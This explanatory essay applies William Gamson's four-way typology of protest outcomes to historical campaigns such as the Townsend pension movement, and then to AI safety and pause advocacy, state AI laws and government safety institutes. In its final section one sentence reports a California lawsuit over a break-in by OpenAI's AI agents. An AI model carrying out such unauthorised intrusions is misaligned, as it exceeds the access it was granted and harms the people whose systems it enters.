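# Gamson's typology of protest outcomes and what AI safety advocacy has achieved

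## Gamson's study of 53 protest groups and its four outcomes

*The Strategy of Social Protest* is a 1975 book by the American sociologist William Gamson about why some protest groups win and others lose. The groups he compared wanted very different things, so he needed a definition of winning that would fit all of them. He judged each group by whether its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate spokesman for the people it claimed to represent, and whether those people gained anything new. These two criteria combine to give four possible outcomes, which Gamson named full response, co-optation, preemption and collapse. The scheme fits any campaign with an identifiable opponent, including today's campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

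### What Gamson was testing

Gamson wrote against the pluralist view, held by Robert Dahl among others, that many competing groups shared power in the United States and that the political system was open to newcomers. On this view, people with a grievance could organise, bargain and get a hearing through ordinary channels, so protest was hard to explain as a sensible way of getting what one wants. Many scholars of the time instead explained it psychologically, as an outburst by frustrated or uprooted people. Gamson thought protesters were as calculating as a lobbyist who wants a favour. *Three Perspectives on Three Books* (Williams, Gamson and Tilly, 1981), an account of how other scholars had used his work, quotes his claim that rebellion "is simply politics by other means".

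To test the pluralist picture, Gamson recorded what became of 53 groups that were new to American politics and active between 1800 and 1945. The sociologist Fuller notes that Gamson drew them at random from the hundreds that existed in those years. Random selection matters because historians mostly write about movements that became famous, and a study of only those movements would reveal little about what usually happens to people who organise.

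Gamson then answered the same questions about each group: what it demanded, how it ran itself, what tactics it used, how its opponents treated it and what its people got. He relied on historians' books wherever he could and went to original documents only as a last resort. He acknowledged that each challenge had "a thousand unique features that have been studiously ignored". Historians largely ignored his book. Williams and colleagues collected a hundred-odd articles and reviews on it and two related books, and among them Gamson noticed only one passing reference to his own book in a history journal. Sociologists took it up at once, and they could check his calculations because he had printed his complete data in the book.

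### The terms

Gamson studied what he called challenging groups. A challenging group tries to mobilise people whom nobody has yet mobilised, and its opponent is outside that group of people. The first condition excludes a long-established lobby that speaks for members it already has, and the second excludes a temperance club that wants only its own members to stop drinking.

The antagonist is the government, company or other body whose conduct the group wants to change. The beneficiary is the set of people the group says would gain if it won. They need not be members. For example, most members of a typical Northern anti-slavery society were free, and the beneficiary was the enslaved population of the South.

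Acceptance means, in the wording that Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, quotes from the book, that antagonists come to treat the group as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests". Gamson looked for four signs of it:

- consultation, where the antagonist seeks out the group's views;
- negotiation, where the two sides bargain;
- formal recognition, where the antagonist acknowledges in explicit terms that the group speaks for its people;
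- inclusion, where the group's people take up positions inside the antagonist's own organisation while keeping their standing in the group.

All four are actions an antagonist takes towards a group. A group can therefore have newspaper coverage, public sympathy and a widely discussed demand without having any acceptance in this sense.

For the second measure, new advantages, Gamson asked whether, "during the challenge and its aftermath", the group's beneficiaries gained something of the kind it had sought for them. He treated a challenge as over when the group disbanded, when it stopped campaigning, or when its antagonists accepted it. Because the measure includes the aftermath, a law passed after a group has dissolved can still count as a gain for the people it spoke for. The definition does not require the group to have caused the gain, and critics soon objected to this.

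### Four outcomes

| | Beneficiary gains new advantages | Beneficiary gains nothing new |
|---|---|---|
| **Antagonist accepts the group** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Antagonist does not accept the group** | Preemption | Collapse |

A new tenants' union that fights a city housing authority over repairs could meet any of Gamson's four outcomes. If the authority recognises the union, bargains with it and mends the roofs, the outcome is a full response. If it gives the union's leaders seats on an advisory board but doesn't mend the roofs, the outcome is co-optation. If it refuses to meet the union but starts a repair programme, the outcome is preemption. If it neither meets the union nor mends anything, the outcome is collapse, even if the union survives for years.

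Three of these labels have everyday or legal meanings that differ from Gamson's. He uses co-optation to mean acceptance without gains, whatever anyone intended. In ordinary speech, the word suggests that an opponent has absorbed a movement's people or language in order to weaken it. Preemption here does not refer to a national law overriding a local one. Collapse describes what the group won, so the label can apply to a healthy organisation.

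The sociologist James Fendrich applied Gamson's two criteria, recognition and new advantages, to the United Faculty of Florida, a teachers' union that organised the staff of that state's universities. In a 1977 article, which Williams and colleagues summarise, he judged that the union had won at least short-term success on both. A classification holds only for the date it is made, because an antagonist can later withdraw recognition or take back a pay rise.

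Fuller reports that 26 of the 53 groups, or 49 percent, won most or all of the new advantages they sought. This is ambiguous evidence about pluralism, because the success rate is high for a closed political system but low for an open one. Gamson's stronger evidence against the pluralists was which groups won, since a system that rewards patience and moderation should have favoured the well-behaved groups.

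People now remember the book for its four-way table, but Giugni remarks, with some regret, that Gamson hardly used the typology in his empirical chapters and mostly analysed acceptance and new advantages as two separate measures. The study therefore has findings about what went with acceptance and what went with gains, but very little about why one group ends in co-optation and another in preemption. Using the table to predict an outcome goes beyond what Gamson did with it.

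### Which groups won

Groups with a single issue did better than groups with several. So did groups that offered selective incentives (rewards or penalties that reach only participants, such as strike pay). Successful groups also tended to be bureaucratic and centralised, and to avoid splitting into factions.

Goals also mattered, especially what Gamson called displacement goals, which aim to remove or replace an antagonist rather than change its behavior. Groups with displacement goals rarely succeeded. In *The success of protest groups*, Steedly and Foley (1979) analyzed the same 53 groups with more elaborate statistics and found that those that threatened to replace or destroy established groups usually failed.

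The direction of causation is uncertain in several of these results. Factional fights can ruin a campaign, but losing can also cause members to fight. Similarly, bureaucracy may help groups win, or groups that last longer may have more time both to develop offices and rules and to win something. Gamson's tables compare one trait at a time with one outcome, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

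Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward also disputed that organisation helped, arguing in 1979 that poor people's movements succeed to the extent that they avoid building strong organisations. They had earlier argued, in writing about welfare, that governments make concessions in response to disorder and usually withdraw them once it subsides. In Gamson's terms, such a concession would be a short-lived new advantage, and how one scores it depends on when one assesses the outcome.

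### Violence

The finding on violence was the book's most widely repeated, and the one whose retellings most annoyed Gamson. His essay in *Three Perspectives on Three Books* explains what he had actually found. Fewer than 30 percent of the groups had any violent encounters, so the finding rests on at most 15 groups. Some were attacked by authorities or hostile third parties and could not or did not fight back, and all of these failed. The others fought, though it was not always clear who had started it, and they succeeded slightly more often than average. Violence was a central strategy for no more than one or two of these groups.

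A result of "slightly more often than average", for some fraction of 15 groups, is weak evidence for a general rule about politics. Gamson raised the sampling problem himself, and he had another reason for caution. He thought the pattern undermined the idea that violence comes from desperation, and argued that it grew from "an impatience born of confidence and rising efficacy". If he was right, a group may turn to force because it is already making progress, and the same underlying strength would produce both the violence and the success, with the violence itself contributing little.

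Most readers left all of this out. The sociologist Michael Betz cited the book in 1974, before it was published, for the thesis that pressure and especially violence "pays off". A 1975 review article cited it as support for the view that groups using violence achieve the most notable successes. Gamson objected in 1981, to little effect. In *Was It Worth the Effort?*, a careful survey of the field, Giugni (1998) still wrote that the study "provides empirical evidence of the effectiveness of violence".

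There is better support for the broader claim that groups did better than average when they used what Gamson called constraints. These are tactics that impose disadvantages on the antagonist, most plainly strikes. Even so, evidence from outside his sample is mixed. David Snyder and William Kelly studied some six thousand Italian strikes between 1878 and 1903 and found that violent strikes failed more often than peaceful ones. Philip Taft and Philip Ross reached much the same view of American labour conflicts, but Edward Shorter and Charles Tilly found the opposite in France. Giugni concludes that the useful question is under what circumstances violence matters.

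### Did organisation and tactics matter at all?

The most serious criticism of the book came in 1980 from the sociologist Jack Goldstone, who reanalysed its printed data and concluded that the groups' organisation and tactics had no effect on whether they succeeded. He also objected to the large share of trade unions in the sample, to how Gamson had defined and measured success, and to the use of simple tables, which could not show the relative importance of different causes. Giugni lists other critics who raised similar points, including Morris Zelditch, who doubted that the 53 cases were independent because one group's success may have depended on another's.

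Goldstone's own test examined the timing of success, using a stochastic model that gives success some probability of occurring in each period. If good organisation or shrewd tactics caused success, groups that had them should tend to succeed sooner. He found that the timing was independent of both. He argued that groups succeeded because of broad national crises, regardless of their internal characteristics. On this reading, a campaign's leaders control very little apart from whether their group still exists when a crisis comes.

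Gamson had seen part of this himself. He found little difference between how groups did in quiet and turbulent times, but political crises did seem to affect outcomes. He and Goldstone therefore disagreed mainly about whether anything besides crises helps. Gamson replied in the same journal in 1980, and a year later he described the exchange in the third person, with some irony. He cast Goldstone as the technician who worried about unscientific methods and lost sight of the theoretical argument and the actual historical groups, and himself as the broader scholar. He admitted that this was the easier position to defend. His criticism of Goldstone's priorities is fair, but it does not refute the result on timing.

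Other sociologists tried to settle the matter with better statistics. Steedly and Foley had already used multiple regression and related techniques, which estimate the weight of each trait while holding the others constant. That answers the complaint about one-at-a-time tables. In order of importance, success went with:

1. the absence of a displacement goal
2. the number of alliances
3. the absence of factions
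4. specific and limited goals
5. a willingness to use sanctions

Their models accounted for most of the variation in success among the groups, though a good fit is easy to get with many traits and only 53 cases. They also found that violence added little to the prediction. Giugni still counts their work among the reanalyses that support Gamson's findings on force, probably because sanctions, like Gamson's constraints, include much more than violence.

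In 1981, John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross examined what controlled whether protest groups succeeded. They sorted the possible causes into those the protesters controlled, those that depended on third parties, and those that belonged to the situation. They then used path analysis, a method that estimates how much one factor affects an outcome directly and how much it does so through other factors. In their analysis, the protesters' own characteristics mattered most, with beliefs and goals ahead of organisation. Path analysis requires the researcher to assume the causal order of the factors beforehand, so it can measure the links between them but cannot show that the assumed order is right.

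In 1992, Scott Frey and colleagues published the reanalysis that bears most directly on Goldstone. Because part of the dispute was about the data themselves, they ran the analysis on three versions: Gamson's original sample, one with the changes Goldstone had proposed, and one with changes of their own. They examined only new advantages, not acceptance, and found that having no displacement goal and having no factions were both important for winning them. They also called for a model that "incorporates both strategy and structural constraints", which concedes to Goldstone that the setting matters too.

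These reanalyses agree with one another more than with Goldstone, but they are not independent confirmations, because they all use the same 53 groups and, apart from the recoding, the same reading of the same history books. If Gamson's sample was unusual, for instance in how many unions it included, they all share that flaw. Goldstone's argument is about why a group ended up with recognition or gains, so a reader who accepts all of it can still use the four outcomes to describe which of the two the group got.

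The finding that groups with displacement goals were less likely to succeed is the best supported, because it held up when both the method and the data changed. The measure of acceptance alone would be weak evidence for it, since an antagonist can hardly treat a group that wants to abolish it as a valid spokesman, and such groups therefore fail almost by definition. But Frey and colleagues found the same handicap when they counted only what the beneficiaries gained, a measure that doesn't have this problem.

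## How to classify a campaign's outcome

Two careful people can put the same campaign in different cells of Gamson's table because they made different choices before classifying it. A seven-step procedure makes those choices explicit. The Townsend Plan, an American pension campaign of the 1930s, is a good test case because its classification changes with nearly every choice.

Francis Townsend, a doctor in California, started the campaign in 1934. He wanted the federal government to pay $200 a month to Americans aged sixty or over, funded by a special sales tax, if they did no paid work and spent the money within the month. Amenta and Elliott (2019), in *What Drives Progressive Policy?*, put the campaign's membership in early 1936 at about 1.5 million, in some 8,000 local clubs. Congress rejected bills based on the plan. In August 1935 it passed the Social Security Act, which created two smaller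 schemes: Old Age Assistance, under which the federal government matched what states spent on pensions for the elderly poor, and Old Age Insurance, which Americans now call Social Security.

The sociologists Edwin Amenta and Michael Young use the campaign as their main example in a chapter of *How Social Movements Matter* (Giugni, McAdam and Tilly, 1999). They apply Gamson's standard to it but don't cite any coding by Gamson, so the scores below are an interpretation based on his rules.

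### 1. Name one group, one antagonist and one demand

Each organisation should be scored separately, because groups within a movement can want different things. While Townsend asked for $200 a month, Colorado's National Annuity League won a state ballot initiative in 1936 for a minimum of $45 a month. California's "Ham and Eggs" campaign wanted $30 every Thursday, and lost in 1938. Scoring "the pension movement" as a whole would credit Townsend's clubs with the League's victory in Colorado. A sign of this mistake is that the evidence of acceptance comes from one organisation and the evidence of gains from another.

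Zelditch objected that a group's outcome can depend on other groups, even when the analysis names only one. A government may concede something to a moderate group because a radical one has frightened it. The remedy is to list the rival groups now and return to them at step six.

The choice of antagonist matters as much. California's legislature could formally ask Congress to pass the Townsend Plan. That request looks like acceptance if California is the antagonist, but it is much weaker evidence of acceptance by the federal government. This example treats the federal government as the antagonist and the $200 pension as the demand.

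### 2. Name the beneficiary

Townsend's followers claimed that their plan would help everyone because the spending would end unemployment. Amenta and Young instead identify the beneficiaries as the elderly, who gave the campaign most of its support and would have received the money. Beneficiaries are harder to identify in other cases. Amenta and Young ask whether an animal rights campaign benefits the animals or the people who love them, and the answer determines whether one looks for less suffering among the animals or less distress among those people.

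Almost any good news counts as a victory if the beneficiary is defined too broadly. If Townsend's beneficiary were "everyone", for example, the economic recovery would count. Too narrow a definition makes posts and privileges for the leaders look like gains. Amenta and Young discount anything that reaches only activists and their organisations.

### 3. Fix the period

Gamson counted gains made up to fifteen years after a challenge ended. The Townsend movement had decayed by 1950, so its window could extend to 1965, when Congress created Medicare. A window ending in July 1935 would include no gains.

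An early verdict of success can also be wrong. The Narmada Bachao Andolan, an Indian movement of people whom a large dam would displace, persuaded the World Bank to withdraw from the project. *Conceptualising Success and Failure for Social Movements* (Saeed, 2009) recounts that the withdrawal removed the campaigners' outside leverage over the Indian state, and that India's Supreme Court eventually approved the dam.

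The classification of a campaign that is still running is provisional and needs a date. If ending the assessment period a year or two earlier or later would put the campaign in a different cell of Gamson's typology, it is more honest to report both classifications.

### 4. Score acceptance

The evidence of acceptance is Gamson's four signs, from consultation to inclusion, and they must come from the antagonist named in step one. Townsend's organisation got a hearing in Congress, but *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) notes that it could not present coherent testimony there. In 1936 a select committee of the House of Representatives investigated the pension organisations, which suggests that the House did not regard them as valid spokesmen. Many candidates endorsed by Townsend's organisation won seats in 1938, so it had supporters in Congress,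 but there is little sign that the government bargained with it. The fair score is no acceptance, with moderate confidence.

Friendly words from politicians are the most common false sign of success. Frank Merriam, a conservative Republican running for governor of California in 1934, endorsed the Townsend Plan because, according to Amenta and Young, he saw that the endorsement didn't oblige him to do anything. Appointments can also mislead. A government that puts a pensioner on a pensions board has included one of the beneficiaries, which is different from including the group that campaigned for pensions.

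Some groups don't want acceptance. Saeed points out that for radical anti-capitalist organisations inclusion "would be an anathema". Preemption is the best outcome in Gamson's table that such a group can achieve without betraying its principles. The scorer should therefore record whether a group sought acceptance, and not count the lack of it as a defeat if the group didn't.

### 5. Score new advantages

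The Townsend Plan won nothing by the strictest standard, because no government ever adopted it. Amenta and Young take this to be Gamson's standard, under which a group succeeds if its stated programme is mainly realised. But Gamson's own wording is a gain of the kind the group had sought, which could include a smaller pension than the plan proposed. Researchers have proposed two solutions to this kind of problem.

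The first is Amenta and Young's collective goods criterion. A collective good is an advantage that reaches a whole group, including people who took no part in the campaign. The scorer asks how much the campaign improved matters for its beneficiaries, whether or not the improvement was in its programme. The scorer still starts with the programme, but separates the parts that would help the beneficiaries from the parts that wouldn't, and then looks for benefits that the group never asked for. Townsend's plan would have forced older people to stop working, and winning that clause alone would have been a loss for them. Gamson doubted that some proposals of Father Coughlin's National Union for Social Justice, a group in his sample from the same years, would have helped its poor and unemployed constituents.

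Amenta and Young also rank gains by how long they last. The lowest rank is a one-off payment, such as the early bonus that First World War veterans won in 1936. A benefit that continues until somebody repeals it ranks higher, and most campaigns aim for this kind. The highest rank is a change that gives the beneficiaries more power over later decisions, such as the right to vote.

Unlike Gamson's table, Amenta and Young's scale includes negative outcomes. In California's 1934 election, the Townsend movement opposed Merriam's rival, Upton Sinclair, who had promised pensions of $50 a month but would not endorse its $200 plan. If that opposition helped to defeat Sinclair, the campaign may have cost elderly Californians money. Amenta and Young leave open whether it did. Gamson's table has only "new advantages" and "none", so it doesn't distinguish this kind of backlash from no effect.

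Applying the criterion requires somebody to decide what is good for the beneficiaries. A generous scorer can nearly always find some benefit, so it helps to write down what would count before looking at the campaign's results.

The second repair divides success into stages. The political scientist Paul Schumaker proposed five in 1975, and later scholars added structural change. The stages are easier to see with the Townsend Plan set beside them:

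| Stage | What counts | The Townsend Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The antagonist gives the group a hearing | The organisation testified in Congress |
| Agenda | The demand comes up for decision | Congress considered legislation based on the plan |
| Policy | The antagonist adopts a law or rule | No $200 pension; smaller pensions in the 1935 Act |
| Output | Officials carry the law out | Every state had Old Age Assistance by the end of the decade |
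| Impact | The law has its intended effect | In 1939 the average payment was about $20 a month |
| Structural change | The system gives the group more influence in future | None apparent |

Twenty dollars is a tenth of what Townsend had asked for. With a yes-or-no score, we would have to record that as either a gain or nothing, and either choice loses information.

The later stages matter because a law can pass and change little, which a scorer who stopped at the policy stage would miss. Saeed cites Loewen's study of elections in 1971, six years after the Voting Rights Act, in which white poll watchers took away a small share of the Black vote in majority-Black districts and helped defeat Black candidates.

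The choice of measure can determine whether researchers find that protest had an effect. In *Protest and Opportunities*, Kolb compares two studies of whether the civil rights movement affected equal employment laws. Burstein counted the sponsors of bills and found that protest had no influence, while Santoro rated how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong influence.

### 6. Ask whether the group caused them

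This step, an addition to Gamson's scheme, is to judge what would have happened without the group. This is hard because the conditions that produce a campaign often produce the reform as well. The Depression impoverished older people, which drew many of them to Townsend's clubs and also gave politicians a reason to act.

Sometimes something else explains a campaign's apparent effect. *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* (Suh, 2012) describes a study of the United States between 1956 and 1979, in which Soule and colleagues tested the common belief that women's movements had increased support in Congress for women's issues. They found that the growing number of women in paid work explained the link. People can also gain with hardly any campaigning. Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians benefited from federal affirmative action rules, although Skrentny found that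 the organisations representing them had done little to obtain those rules. Such a gain could be mistaken for preemption in Gamson's table.

For a historical case, Amenta and Young ask for evidence that the group did at least one of three things: changed what political leaders planned to do, changed the content of a proposal, or changed the votes of legislators whom the bill needed. They treat each as raising the expected value of the benefit, which one can write as

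expected benefit = (chance that the issue reaches the agenda) × (chance that the bill then passes) × (value of what the bill contains).

A group that raises any one of these has had influence, even if the bill dies, but the beneficiaries receive nothing if any of them is zero.

The easiest way to test whether a group influenced a decision is to check the timing. If the group was inactive when the decision was made, its influence is doubtful, but activity at that time is only weak evidence of influence by itself. A stronger test compares outcomes in places where the group was strong with outcomes where it was weak, while allowing for other causes such as which party governed.

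The timing of the Townsend Plan's growth is mixed evidence of its influence. The campaign was already large when Congress passed the Social Security Act, and Piven and Cloward suggested that it deserved credit for the Act's old-age benefits. But it kept growing afterwards, and the Democrats had won a landslide in 1932 and gained more seats in 1934, so they had the votes and their own reasons to legislate. The evidence that the campaign influenced later policy is stronger. Amenta and colleagues report earlier research which found that states spent more on old-age programmes when Townsend-endorsed legislators held office, and that senators' votes on a key pension bill depended partly on the movement's electoral work. Amenta and Elliott compared the states to find which combinations of conditions went together with generous old-age programmes. They concluded that either a left-leaning government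 or a social movement could start a generous policy, which the policy's own supporters and administrators could then sustain.

When a gain follows a campaign by a small or new group, the sensible starting assumption is that somebody else caused it. Amenta and colleagues tallied 54 analyses of movements in leading journals between 2001 and 2009, and all but four found some positive influence. But scholars mostly study big movements. Only 3 of the 24 analyses of the three most prominent movements (labour, Black civil rights and feminism) found weak influence or none, while 13 of the 30 analyses of other movements found weak, no or negative influence. A later review, *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024), covered articles from 68 journals that estimated the effects of both public opinion and advocacy, and found that most often neither influenced policy.

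### 7. Place the case in a cell and state the confidence

Judged by its stated programme, the Townsend Plan's outcome was collapse, because it won neither acceptance nor the $200 pension. Under the collective goods criterion, the outcome was preemption, because older Americans made a large and lasting gain but the government did not accept the group. If the group must also have caused the gain, preemption is still the best classification, but it is less certain and rests more on the years after 1935 than on the Act itself.

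A single confidence rating for the whole classification would hide which parts are doubtful. Older people almost certainly gained, and the federal government probably did not accept the group. The group probably deserves some of the credit for those gains, but nobody knows how much. The first two claims do not depend on the third.

### Why scholars left the table behind, and what it still does well

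By 2010, according to Amenta and colleagues, scholars of political outcomes had dropped or modified both of Gamson's measures, mainly because they are poor indicators of a movement's influence over a state. A group with far-reaching goals can fail by its own programme and still win a great deal, while another can succeed at something trivial. Backlash and gains that a group didn't cause also make its influence harder to judge. Acceptance seldom distinguishes one group from another because democratic states recognise nearly every organisation that asks. Amenta and Young add that recognition alone does nothing for a group's beneficiaries and may lead its leaders to betray them.

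The objection to acceptance is weaker when the antagonist is a company. Democratic norms don't oblige a firm to meet its critics, and whether an employer will bargain with a union is often the main dispute. Twenty of Gamson's 53 groups were occupational, and most of those presumably faced private antagonists.

Gamson's standard for gains also works well where a movement has one large, clear goal. Amenta and colleagues give votes for women and the prohibition of alcohol as examples. The table stops people from mistaking seats on committees for gains. The practical course is to keep the four cells as a summary and add the stage reached and the evidence that the campaign caused the outcome.

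### When the demand is to prevent a catastrophe

Some campaigns, including those about advanced AI, aim to prevent a disaster. This complicates step two of the procedure, because the beneficiary is everyone, including the antagonist's own staff. No antagonist is likely to recognise a group as the spokesman for all of humanity, so acceptance has to mean only that the antagonist consults the group, or bargains with it, about the danger.

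Step five is harder to judge, because the gain is a disaster that does not happen. If the disaster never comes, the campaign may have prevented it, something else may have, or the danger may always have been small. If it does come, the campaign may still have delayed it or made it less likely. Nobody can tell which of these is true from a single history.

Researchers can score something that didn't happen if they have a baseline. Kolb studied movements against nuclear power in eighteen industrialised countries. For the years before the Chernobyl accident, he measured the outcome as the percentage of each government's planned nuclear capacity that was not built. Even then, other scholars questioned whether protest had caused the cuts. Governments publish plans for power stations, but there is no comparable baseline for catastrophes that a campaign might have prevented.

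What one can score is the conduct that is supposed to lead to the disaster, and there are three things to look for:

- **binding rules**, meaning that the antagonist has a duty it cannot drop when it likes;
- **enforcement**, meaning that somebody checks and has imposed a penalty or stopped something;
- **changed conduct**, meaning that the antagonist has given up or delayed something it had planned, or has taken a precaution it would otherwise have skipped.

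The first two correspond to Schumaker's policy and output stages. Changed conduct replaces his impact stage, and judging it requires a baseline like Kolb's, preferably what the antagonist had announced before the campaign began.

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s shows how such a score might look. It failed to achieve its goal of halting the arms race. But a textbook chapter on movement outcomes credits it with putting arms control on President Reagan's agenda and pushing him into negotiations with the Soviet Union, which ended in a treaty. That counts as a gain on the agenda and a contribution to a binding rule. Two people who agree on every score could still disagree about whether the campaign made nuclear war less likely, because the answer depends on their theory of how nuclear wars start.

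## What AI safety and pause campaigns have won from governments

Some AI safety campaigners want governments to stop companies from building the most powerful AI systems, temporarily or permanently. Others want rules that make companies test those systems, disclose the risks and answer for any harm. As of early December 2026, governments have granted part of the second demand and none of the first. No published study seems to have applied Gamson's typology to either demand, so any classification here is an interpretation as of that date.

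### Who is asking for what

The pause demand dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. Its signatories, eventually more than 30,000, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. In October 2025 the institute went further and published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work) until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

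PauseAI, a volunteer network that began in 2023, wants a global treaty to pause frontier AI (the most capable systems). In February 2026 it called a demonstration outside the European Parliament to ask the EU to open negotiations on such a treaty. Stop AI, a smaller group, wants a permanent ban, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

Crowds at AI safety protests are growing from a very low base. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) quotes PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, as saying that two people came to its first protest, in 2023. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that a London march in February 2026 drew about 300 people at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a protest the summer before. PauseAI described its rally of 21 November 2026 as its largest. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026)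 puts attendance at around 1,000 but gives no source. Growth has also been uneven. In September, Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people at a protest in the industry's home city.

The groups campaigning for testing, disclosure and liability rules work mostly through state legislatures. Encode, the best known of them, began as a youth movement and roughly fits Gamson's definition of a challenging group. Several of its allies are small teams of experts who don't try to mobilise anybody, so Gamson would probably have left them out of his sample.

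### The demand for a pause

No government has imposed a pause, so the score for new advantages is easy. Acceptance varies from one organisation to another.

In November 2023, eight months after the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in its letter, the British government invited the institute to an international summit on AI safety that it held at Bletchley Park. The institute was consulted but did not get the pause, which is co-optation in Gamson's sense.

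PauseAI's list of its protests includes one outside the gates of Bletchley Park on the summit's first day, and earlier ones that demanded a summit. The group is unlikely to have brought about the international summit, since its campaign had recently consisted of two people outside an office. It had also asked for a summit to pause AI, which the British government never offered.

PauseAI has since gained some access to legislators. PauseAI UK reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act, discussed the law's limits with its members in Brussels. Another member of the Parliament told PauseAI that she agreed with the group but could not act without public support. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than 70 British parliamentarians called for international safeguards on superintelligence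 in September 2026. These legislators are sympathetic as individuals, but neither the British government nor the EU has bargained with PauseAI over a pause, so the fairest classification is collapse.

The campaign has got furthest on paper in the United States. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The sponsors' summary, by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists its main terms:

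- a permanent ban on systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity;
- a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place;
- up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the ban, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies;
- a duty on the United States to pursue international agreements against superintelligence.

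The bill has not become law. Employees of several leading AI companies endorsed it, but Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The week the bill was released, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that praised the sponsors, declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

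On Schumaker's scale of stages, the campaign has gained access and barely reached the agenda, since a bill can sit in Congress without ever coming up for decision. In Gamson's typology, the federal outcome is collapse, though that could change quickly. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Such a law would be a new advantage even if it fell well short of a pause.

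### Is a ban a displacement goal?

Groups that sought to displace their antagonists did badly in Gamson's sample, so it matters a good deal whether seeking a ban on superintelligence counts as a displacement goal. It doesn't if the antagonist is a government. PauseAI wants existing governments to use their ordinary powers, and a government that banned superintelligence would have more authority than before.

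If the antagonist is an AI company, a ban looks much more like displacement. OpenAI exists to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, and the Sanders bill would outlaw systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition may cover products already on sale, as the magazine Reason objected in the headline of its November 2026 article on the bill. A company that kept selling them could be dissolved. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, would lose one line of business under the same ban.

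Gamson's wording supports the narrower reading, because outlawing a product is different from replacing the firm that makes it. The handicap may still apply, since a company that expects to lose everything will fight harder than one that expects a delay. Stop AI's permanent ban would threaten the existence of several laboratories, while a six-month halt in training threatened none.

### State laws on testing and disclosure

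In California an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill by proposing it and helping a legislator to steer it through the legislature. Encode was a sponsor of SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, and of its successor, SB 53. Sponsors negotiate over the text, so sponsorship is better evidence of acceptance than a hearing or a friendly speech. The bills also show the concessions made in those negotiations.

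| Bill | Main duties for the largest developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, pay for yearly outside audits; the state could sue over catastrophic harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
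| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, saying it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He asked a panel of academics for advice, and Wiener drew on its report for SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. SB 53 left out the earlier bill's audits, shutdown requirement and special grounds for suing over catastrophic harm. New York also weakened its bill. The legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that forbade companies to release a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. In negotiations, Governor Kathy Hochul got that prohibition removed and the maximum first fine cut to $1 million.

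An audit requirement lost in the 2024 veto has since been adopted in Illinois. The state's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Anyone scoring the audit demand at the time of the veto would have recorded it as a defeat.

These rules are binding, but there is little evidence of enforcement. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a break-in by the company's AI agents, but the suit has not yet led to a penalty. There is even less evidence that the rules have changed companies' conduct, because the leading companies had published safety frameworks before any state required it. For those companies, the laws mainly add a requirement to keep doing so.

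It is reasonable to call this a full response if disclosure without liability counts as a gain "of the kind sought". Someone who measured the result against the main provisions of SB 1047 would call it co-optation. The laws also may not last, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could still pass a law overriding them.

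### The government safety institutes

In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute also asked for new regulatory authorities and public oversight of powerful systems. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute that November to test advanced models and develop ways of measuring their dangers. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* counts the British institute among the main achievements of the "inside game", in which safety advocates work within governments and companies. It notes that the institute recruited technical staff from leading laboratories and inspired similar bodies elsewhere.

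Hiring of this kind resembles what Gamson called inclusion, but it isn't quite the same. When the American institute made Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, its head of AI safety in 2024, he came as an expert rather than as a representative of a constituency. The stronger evidence of acceptance in Britain is that the government consulted safety organisations at Bletchley and then built something many of them wanted.

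In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit, leaving it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. This set back campaigners worried about discrimination far more than those who mainly fear catastrophe. In June the Trump administration, which had already rescinded the Biden executive order on AI, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the center to work through voluntary agreements, look for security risks, assess foreign systems and resist burdensome regulation by other countries.

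Neither body can stop a company from releasing a model. Their testing is far from oversight, but it has benefited the public through small changes to products. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which the company then fixed.

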